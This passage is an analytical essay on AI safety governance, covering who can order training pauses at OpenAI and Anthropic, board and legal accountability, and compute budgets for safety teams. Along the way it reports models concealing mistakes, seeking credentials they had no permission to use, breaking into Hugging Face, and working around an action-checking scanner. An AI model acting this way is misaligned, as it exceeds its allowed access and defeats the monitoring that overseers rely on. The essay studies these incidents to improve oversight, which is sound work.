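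OpenAI called the breach its most severe event of this kind, but there were others. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported cases going back to the previous October, most of them during training or testing. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and put files on the public internet. These cases are good evidence that a model can affect the outside world before its release. The harms were tiny compared with the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, so they are weak evidence about how bad the effects could be.

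To act earlier, a safety executive would need the power to stop a training run or keep one from starting. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so a pause delays the run but loses little finished work, although expensive chips may sit idle.

Control over internal deployment is a separate power. It means deciding which employees may use an unreleased model and whether the model can access the company's source code, its messages or the internet.

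The executive also needs computing power and staff. Someone with the authority to stop a training run might be unable to get the computing time to find out whether to stop it.

### Who ordered the pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and October 2026. The table uses OpenAI's statements and, for late September, the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Date | Decision | Who decided |
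| --- | --- | --- |
| Just after the July incident | Stop using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Not named |
| Between the incident and 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | Not named |
| 7 August | Pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Not named |
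| By 18 August | Hold back the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not named |
| 28 August | Restart that run | Not named |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and judge its safeguards good enough for release | Not named |
| 20 September | Halt training and testing of the most capable models until 1 October | Not named |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. In its August statement on pacing development, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pauses, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. But OpenAI wrote "we" throughout that statement and the ones on Astra before and after it, so readers cannot tell whether a safety executive demanded the pauses, agreed to them or learned of them afterwards.

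If OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework's usual procedure in August, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only gave advice, and Sam Altman or someone he had chosen made the decisions. Altman talked about the pace of development as his responsibility. He told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, according to Forkast.

Mia Glaese, the vice president whom OpenAI had put in charge of both research and safety in July, also represented the slowdown publicly. She presented the Critical finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). She was therefore probably closely involved, but this doesn't show whether she could have ordered a pause herself or overruled a subordinate who wanted one.

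### A rule or a choice

A safety executive is in a much stronger position when a rule requires a pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the Astra slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework, and Fortune gave a similar account.

OpenAI's rule covers a model that reaches the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule this out, but it applied stricter controls anyway, as it had done with ChatGPT agent in biology. OpenAI later explained that it had paused the training for two weeks for a different reason, to strengthen its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had no part.

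OpenAI seems to have acted partly under a rule and partly by choice. Under the rule, concluding that a model is Critical triggers development safeguards, so someone whose finding counts as the company's has limited power over training, even without a formal right to stop a run. In cases the rule doesn't cover, that person has to persuade the chief executive.

The assessor can also lose influence over when a pause ends. OpenAI restarted its largest run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say who confirmed that the run met them. If the research department both writes the requirements and certifies that it has met them, an executive who started the pause has little control over how long it lasts.

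OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, which would help. In September the company was still working on a framework to formalize the practice, and it described full safety cases, like those nuclear and aviation companies use, as an aspiration. If a company also required its safety executive to accept the documentation, training could not continue without the executive's approval. The requirement would mostly just produce better documentation if the research team could accept its own documents.

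### From an alarm to a stop

A dangerous event during training can be over before an executive reads the first message about it, so OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most urgent alerts relies on the staff who are on call.

On 20 September, a model in training contacted an outside service that it should not have been able to reach. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that.

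If this alert belonged to the most urgent class, the staff took several times as long as the rule allows. Automated detection was fairly quick, and most of the delay came after a person started investigating. Perhaps the investigator needed the time to understand what had happened, or wasn't sure who could authorise a stop. Some of the delay may also have been mechanical.

OpenAI has since reduced any technical delay in carrying out an instruction to stop a model. In November it announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI is trying to reduce that time to zero.

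With a system this fast, nearly all of the remaining delay is in human judgment. What matters most is who may order a run stopped, which the newspaper's account does not identify. The safeguard is much better if the most junior person on call can give the order without fear of a reprimand than if that person must first find a vice president. A safety executive can contribute more by defending staff who stop a run for a false alarm than by reserving the decision for their own office.

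### Restricting internal use

During internal deployment, a model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Under the controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's staff first test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily they can monitor it. They also install the filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have, and monitor all use of frontier models.

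A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and a second before release. According to 日本時事新聞, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the SAG may check them, which is a weaker role than its duty to review releases. The newspaper does not report who carries out the safety reviews or who has the power to fail a model.

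OpenAI has restricted internal deployment at least once. A new model built for very long tasks worked around a scanner that was supposed to check its actions, and its reasoning described the workaround. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safeguards to check whole sequences of actions, because each action could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI again attributed the decision only to "we", without identifying who made it.

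A safety executive may find internal use of a model harder to restrict than its release. A release has a date, so everyone knows when objections are due. Internal use can grow from twenty engineers to two thousand without anyone making a decision that seems important. Restricting it also takes a useful tool away from the executive's colleagues, some of whom may be using it to build safeguards.

A safety executive who can intervene only at launch may be unable to reduce most of the early risk. Suppose Lind, the safety executive from the earlier examples, can veto a release but has no power over internal use. The company uses a model internally for 16 weeks before launch, with a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of a serious incident each week. The chance of at least one incident by launch day is about 8% (1 − 0.995¹⁶), and Lind's veto does not reduce it.

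Banning internal use would go too far, though. OpenAI uses what it learns about a model's behavior in real work to decide about release, so a ban would deprive Lind of some of the best evidence available. It would usually be more sensible to let Lind limit the number of users, disconnect the model from sensitive systems or require a person to approve certain actions. Lind would also need to be able to impose these limits immediately and defend them afterwards, because the company would remain exposed to the risk during any negotiation.

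### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

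OpenAI's pauses came after a break-in or a worrying test result. Anthropic's delay came before a run had started, when it had no incident or bad result to explain and could probably have gone ahead without much public criticism. The delay is therefore somewhat better evidence that a company's leaders will accept a delay for safety when nothing has just gone wrong. But it is only one case, and the leaders chose the length of the delay themselves.

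It is much weaker evidence of who holds the power, since Anthropic's policy makes Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly responsible for decisions about development. Amodei might have proposed the delay, or the RSO might have spent a month persuading him. He would probably have announced it in either case, because chief executives announce most important decisions.

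The case shows that a pause is possible when the chief executive supports it. Outsiders could tell whether the RSO has independent power over training only if they saw a run stop against Amodei's wishes or continue over the RSO's written objection. Anthropic has a reason not to publicise either.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. A safety executive can insist on a fixed wait without having to prove each time that the new model is dangerous, but would still need enough staff and computing power to learn something useful in the 14 days.

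### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to guarantee such resources. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Its Preparedness team, set up a few months later, had a different task.

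Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team they had led and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests and that it had never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised. Most of this evidence is anonymous, but it is consistent with Leike's public post.

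Altman restated the promise in broader terms that summer, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI had originally promised the computing power to one team for one research problem. Under the new wording, it could count testing, filters and monitoring in any department toward the 20%, and no team leader could claim a particular share.

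The original wording also promised less than it seemed to, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, and so promised 20. If its total doubled every year, those 20 units would be 1.25% of the 1,600 it had after four years.

A better promise would state what total the percentage applies to, when the team can use its share, and who settles disputes. Who settles disputes matters most. If the team has to ask the research leadership for each allocation, the leadership can break the promise by refusing requests one at a time, perhaps without anyone ever deciding to abandon it.

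### Authority without a budget

Critics of safety posts often argue that a safety executive without a budget has authority in name only, and the Superalignment team's experience is their best example. An executive can forbid a dangerous release only after someone has found the danger. Finding it takes computing time and skilled people, and so does building a safeguard that would let the release go ahead. Whoever controls those resources can therefore weaken the executive's authority without challenging it, simply by delaying access to computing time.

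This argument is strong when the executive only advises. Suppose Lind needs 5,000 chip-days to test a model, which takes 20 days with 250 chips or 100 days with 50. If the company can release the model before the tests finish, it loses nothing by giving Lind only 50 chips, and customers will already be using the model when Lind reports the results.

If the company needs Lind's approval, however, the launch would have to wait 100 days because of the shortage, so the product team has a good reason to find Lind another 200 chips. An executive with a firm right to delay a release or a training run can often obtain a budget, even if the job doesn't come with one. The right has to be credible, though, and colleagues may respond by pressing Lind to approve the model on less evidence.

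A research budget doesn't give a safety executive authority over training or releases. If OpenAI had given the Superalignment team all the computing power it promised, the team could have done much more research, but that would not have given it the right to stop a training run or a launch. Research may matter more than any veto in the long run, but a company can fund it generously and still ignore its safety executive on every release.

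A fixed share of computing power is also a poor measure of whether safety staff have enough, because they may need very little while they design a test and a great deal in the two weeks before a launch. It would help a head of preparedness most to have the right to use computing power before other teams when a finding is urgent. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

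OpenAI's monitoring requirement may be a more durable way to secure resources for safety. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If the monitored work took up half of a company's computing power, monitoring it would use the equivalent of 10% of the total. The amount also varies a good deal between workloads.

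This 20% is very different from the 20% in the Superalignment promise. A research team that wants to run a covered training job must also provide the resources to monitor it, so the resources for monitoring grow automatically as the company trains more, and no safety executive has to ask for them. Leike's team had to request its share of compute from people who had other uses for it.

A company can add the cost of safeguards to a training run only if it already knows how to build them. OpenAI could not have funded its Superalignment team this way, because nobody knew which experiments would work or how much computing power they would need. A safety executive also needs some computing power and a few people with no assigned task, to look for dangers that the current monitors would miss. A busy research department will find this part of the budget the easiest to take back.

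## Accountability to boards and the law

A safety executive with the power to stop a training run can fail to use it. The executive is accountable for that failure only if they must answer to someone who can impose a consequence, such as dismissal, a fine or a ban from the profession.

A company's accountability is separate from its executive's. If Lind, the safety executive in the earlier examples, hides a bad test result and the model does harm, a state can fine the company while Lind keeps the job and the shares. Or the company can dismiss Lind over a release the chief executive insisted on, and pay no penalty itself. Nearly everything governments have required of AI developers so far concerns the company's accountability.

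### The committee above OpenAI's management

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and attached conditions before agreeing not to object.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit the release. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what a delay would cost shareholders.

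In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has not explained publicly which actions this right covers. If it covers every release of a High model, the committee can block a release in advance, which is a much stronger power than the board's power under Appendix B to reverse a decision. But if it covers only the company's general procedures, management can release a model before the committee has formed a view.

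Neither state's conditions mention the head of preparedness or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. If management never shows those directors a worrying test result, this condition doesn't guarantee that Kolter will see it either. A right to question the head of preparedness in private would fill that gap.

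The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information had delayed a release. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. His testimony shows that the committee does more than receive presentations, but not what would happen if the chief executive resisted. Outsiders also don't know which models the committee delayed or for how long.

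The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had staff. A director who gave it two days a month would spend 24 days a year overseeing the work of about 200 safety staff. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves. California required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not done so when the group wrote its review.

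OpenAI's nonprofit is accountable to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the conditions to court, and senior members of the corporation must be available to meet that office every quarter. It is much easier for a state lawyer to check whether the committee still has its powers than to judge whether it used them wisely on a particular model.

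### Christiano's reasons for joining

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 to serve on the committee. He is an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, and he can judge technical evidence for himself.

Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon. He argued that companies might automate AI research, and that the automated researchers could then improve their successors so quickly that superintelligent systems would appear within months. He also argued that training that rewards models for results might teach them to seek power and hide what they had done. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these figures reflected his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

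He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Christiano's appointment makes it harder for management to mislead the committee with a reassuring summary. A director who knows how models cheat on tests is more likely to ask whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, or whether anyone was monitoring an internal experiment. But he still depends on management for the answers unless the committee gets its own staff and independent access to the logs. The committee also falls short of his own standard because it does not routinely publish the delays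 it asks for or its reasons.

### What the laws require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who inside a company should be responsible. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models agree to divide responsibility for "systemic risk" into four parts.

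| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
| --- | --- |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one member of top management who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Someone, such as a head of internal audit, who can tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate |

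This structure is close to Schuett's three lines of defence, with the board above them. A safety executive belongs in the third row, for which the European Commission suggests titles such as chief risk officer or vice president for the safety framework.

OpenAI's July reorganisation fits this division badly. Mia Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so under the code's terms she could not hold the support and monitoring role. Saachi Jain, who reports to her, may not count as top management. Anthropic would have a similar problem if its Responsible Scaling Officer were still its chief science officer. Neither case proves a breach, because either company may have given the role to somebody else. A company that follows the table can presume it has met the commitment, but the code also allows other allocations that suit the company's structure.

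The code also requires a developer's management to oversee whether the people in these roles have "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI, although people could easily disagree about what counts as appropriate.

American states have focused on making companies publish their policies and follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices, but it lets each company decide what those practices are.

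New York briefly went further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that the law firm Davis Polk describes as closer to California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The new text seems to omit the duty to designate senior personnel.

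New York may still return to this idea. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027. The department supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require them to appoint a chief information security officer, who must sign an annual compliance statement with the company's most senior executive. The department can also make some rules for AI developers, but that power may not extend to requiring a signature.

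Illinois comes closest to requiring a check on whether a safety executive has any real power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety duties. Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

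"Empowerment" is the important word, because it could lead a competent auditor to ask for records of every occasion on which the safety executive objected to a release, and of what happened next. The auditor has a right to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. However, an auditor could satisfy the wording by checking only that an organisation chart exists, so the effect of the requirement depends a good deal on how the first few audits are carried out.

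None of these rules requires a company to tell the public who answers for catastrophic risk. The EU code calls for at least one particular executive in that role but does not require the company to publish the name. Illinois requires developers to give the state the names of three contacts, but the main contact's duty is to receive official inquiries, which a junior lawyer could do. The lead auditor must sign the audit, but the executive whose work is being audited does not have to sign anything.

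Illinois also penalizes the company. A developer that fails to follow its own framework, or misleads people about it, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than two years of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. The embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine to a company that investors may value at $1 trillion.

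### OpenAI's answer

The law lets OpenAI choose how to describe who is responsible for managing risk. The section on this in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework names two legal entities, but no person or job title. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI Ireland's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

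Job titles do appear in the section on changing the framework, which lets the head of preparedness and several other executives propose updates. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. A head of preparedness who thought a threshold was too high could propose lowering it, but would have no more formal say over the result than the chief compliance officer.

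The public document covers only one of the EU's four responsibilities, oversight, which it gives to the Irish board. It doesn't identify the executives who own the risk, the executive who monitors them, or anyone who provides assurance. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of a fuller framework, so the version for European regulators may include the missing names. Even then, the public couldn't use them to find out who made a decision.

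The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary can be legally responsible for a model that people in San Francisco designed, trained and tested. They might be able to keep it off the European market, but OpenAI does not explain what they could do about a dangerous training run, or whether the head of preparedness ever reports to them.

Critics also complain that OpenAI has separated its strictest promises from its legally enforceable ones. California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow its governance framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's promise to stop developing a Critical model until it has suitable safeguards is only in the Preparedness Framework. So is the SAG's duty to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, although OpenAI refers readers of the governance framework to the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

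I think the complaint is fair but incomplete. If states could fine a company for breaking any safety promise it published, its lawyers would soon have it promise very little. Keeping a stricter voluntary policy alongside a legal minimum is reasonable as long as someone enforces the voluntary policy. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would have to do that, so the committee's lack of visible staff matters more than it might at a company whose promises were all enforceable in court.

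### Britain's rules for bankers

British banking regulation offers an alternative. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016.

A bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints anyone to certain senior jobs, including chief executive and chief risk officer. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. When the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can punish the manager responsible for that part of the business if they show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

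In 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers were locked out of their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a key supplier was ready.

The main argument for copying the regime is that it would make AI companies decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A statement of responsibilities for each executive would at least have let a regulator find out who had the authority to order OpenAI's pauses in 2026, and who could have ordered one earlier.

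Personal responsibility can also strengthen an executive's position inside the company. Suppose Lind has to sign a statement that the testing was adequate, and could be barred from the industry if the statement was plainly false. Lind then has a good reason to demand raw logs and more time, and the chief executive will find it harder to dismiss the demand as excessive caution. A sensible candidate would also refuse the job without the powers it requires.

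Fines alone would probably not offset what an executive loses by delaying a launch. In the earlier example, a delay cost an executive $200,000 in share value. Abarca's fine was worth about $100,000. If Lind thought there was a 10% chance of a fine that size, its expected cost would be only $10,000. At the same odds, a five-year ban that cost Lind a $555,000 salary each year would have an expected cost of about $280,000.

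The first worry is that safety executives would become scapegoats. Since OpenAI's chief executive accepts the risk of a release, punishing the head of preparedness for a bad one would often punish the wrong person. After a disaster, investigators could easily find a test that Lind should have run, because by then everyone would know where the danger was. The British regime reduces this problem by covering chief executives too, and by asking what was reasonable at the time. But bank regulators have decades of practice in judging which steps are reasonable, while in AI, experts still disagree about where to set a biological threshold.

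Personal liability also encourages defensive paperwork. Lind might write a 300-page report listing every conceivable doubt so that no investigator could find one missing. The chief executive would learn less from it than from a frank three-page one. Lind's staff might do the opposite and keep their doubts out of writing, since anything they wrote could become evidence.

Personal liability would make fewer people want the job, and there are already few candidates. OpenAI has had trouble keeping its senior safety posts filled. I worry more that the remaining candidates might be the people least concerned about a catastrophe, because those who think one is likely would have the most to fear from liability.

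These objections apply mostly to punishing bad judgment, and much less to requiring a company to register who is responsible for what, or to punishing an executive who knowingly withholds a test result from the board. I would start with those two measures and apply them to the chief executive as well. Penalties for careless testing could wait until there is an agreed standard for careful testing.

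### Checking what the executive tells the board

A board can hold a safety executive to account only if it has a source of information other than that executive, most obviously the people who did the testing.

Illinois protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the state or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A large developer must also let them report such concerns anonymously and update them every month on its investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

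Suppose one of Lind's testers believes that Lind stopped a test early because the results were getting worse. The tester can report this without going through Lind, and the directors will hear about it within about three months. This is a useful check on an executive who repeatedly hides things, but it will come too late to affect next Tuesday's launch. It also may not cover an honest disagreement over ambiguous results, because the tester must believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a violation.

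California also protects such employees, but protection is weaker elsewhere. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU code lists not retaliating against people who go to the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought the legal protections had gaps, and recommended that the EU's AI Office set up its own channel for reports from inside AI companies.

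Outside assessors can give a board a second opinion on the evidence. OpenAI describes their work as a protection against "self-confirmation", a company's tendency to find what it expects. An independent report can also strengthen a safety executive's position, because two assessments are harder for a chief executive to dismiss than one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much access companies will give assessors. In a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR also reported that, except where noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Other assessors should also report whether redactions removed anything important, because readers usually have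 no way to know.

METR accepts no payment for these assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its independence has other limits. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR disclosed at the top of its report. OpenAI may have changed nothing of substance, but an assessor that needs a company's approval to publish, and its goodwill to be invited back, has some reason to soften its wording.

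Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a company will pay its auditor but will have to provide access and publish the report. The auditor will mainly check whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A company could therefore follow a weak framework perfectly, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. METR can ask directly how dangerous the models are, but only while companies keep inviting it.

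A board could combine these advantages without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hire the assessor itself, guarantee access in the contract, and receive the full report at the same time as the head of preparedness. If the two assessments differed, the directors would find out before the release and could ask the head of preparedness why.

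## Evidence from AI companies

An assessor hired by the board could tell the directors whether the head of preparedness judged one model correctly. It is much harder to find out whether having a head of preparedness changes how a company behaves. There is little evidence on this, and it has to come from what companies did.

### What an effect would look like

If a safety executive makes a difference, at least one of these should happen more often with the executive than without:

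- The company delays or cancels a launch because of a safety finding.
- It launches on time, but accepts conditions that make the product more expensive to run or less useful.
- It declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold when keeping quiet would pay better.
- Its own staff find a mistake in a safety assessment before outsiders do.

None of these events proves that a safety executive changed the outcome. A company can blame safety for a delay when the product wasn't ready, and a reputation for building dangerously powerful models can be good publicity. An event is evidence of an executive's influence only if colleagues would probably have decided differently without that person, and companies almost never publish enough to show this.

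### Why it is hard to see

AI companies have few launches from which to measure a safety executive's effect. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, led the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International. It would be a large effect if a company delayed 50% of doubtful launches with a safety executive and 30% without one. A researcher would need about 90 doubtful launches with an executive and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. At the rate of Robinson's reports, one company would take more than fifty years to reach that total, even if every launch were doubtful.

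Companies also deliberate in private. Outsiders see no evidence when a safety executive persuades a team to change its plans early on, but if the executive loses an argument in launch week, colleagues may tell a newspaper. Leaks therefore make safety executives look weaker than they are, while company announcements probably make them look stronger.

The timing of appointments also makes their effects hard to judge, because companies create and fill these posts when they expect danger. When Sam Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness, he said OpenAI was working on "extremely powerful models", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do "and not much time to do it!" More alarming findings would probably have followed his appointment even if he had done nothing.

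Company ratings don't establish whether safety executives change outcomes. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored AI developers' risk management, largely from their published policies. Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%. SaferAI's governance criteria include whether a company has an executive risk officer with enough resources, so a company can raise its score by appointing one, regardless of what the officer achieves.

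### Who has led preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI offers the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because its post has been filled and empty several times.

| Dates | Head of preparedness | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, by one account jointly with Lilian Weng until she left in November 2024 | Candela moved to health applications and later to recruiting |
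| Late March 2025 to early February 2026 | Vacant | OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 |
| February to the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI |
| Since August 2026 | Nobody named | The leads for separate risks report to Saachi Jain |

OpenAI described the team in its statement for the British summit, which opened on 1 November 2023, but some published accounts date the team from that December, when OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework.

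SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) names Candela and Weng as joint overseers after Madry, while other accounts name only Candela. Weng was a senior leader of OpenAI's wider safety work, so both accounts may be right.

Candela announced in mid-April 2025 that he had left management three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a health team, so the post stood empty for more than ten months. SiliconANGLE mentions only his move to recruiting, which makes the vacancy look shorter.

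Constantin put Scandinaro's time in the job at around five months, though it was closer to six if he started in early February and left the role at the end of July. He stayed at OpenAI after the July reorganisation with a narrower remit.

### With and without a head

OpenAI had a head of preparedness for about 23 of the 37 months between October 2023 and early December 2026. These are some of its main releases and findings in that time.

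| Head of preparedness | Model | Finding or report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Madry | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Medium risk for persuasion, low in the other categories |
| Candela | o1, from September 2024 | Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Candela | Deep research, February 2025 | Medium in all four categories; the safety report came weeks after the launch |
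| Vacant | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety report; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Vacant | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | First High rating in biology |
| Vacant until that week | A coding model, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity |
| Scandinaro | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Concerning forms of misaligned behaviour |
| Nobody named | Astra, September 2026 | First Critical rating |
| Nobody named | GPT-6.1 Astra, about 1 October 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the launch |

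In the clearest case of OpenAI stopping a release, the company cancelled a model's launch after safety tests went badly, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI seems to have been most cautious when nobody held the job. It announced the High rating for the coding model around the time Scandinaro arrived, so other people must have done most of the testing. That rating, the ratings for ChatGPT agent and Astra, and the cancelled launch were four major decisions, all prepared while the post was empty. If four independent events fell at random over the 37 months, all four would land in the 14 empty months about 2% of the time (0.378⁴).

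This pattern doesn't show that OpenAI becomes more careful when it leaves the job vacant, even though a researcher could call it statistically significant. The four events were not independent, and OpenAI's models were far more capable in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, so the company was more likely to find a model dangerous in the later years.

The failures give a different impression. GPT-4o's testing was rushed under Madry, and the deep research report came late under Candela. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face under Scandinaro. Constantin reported that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it, so much of it would have happened during Scandinaro's time. The missing GPT-4.1 report is the main lapse in the table from a period when the post was vacant. Again, it would be unfair to blame the heads for most of these failures. Scandinaro inherited thresholds, tests and research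 systems that other people had chosen, and none of the three heads lasted a year.

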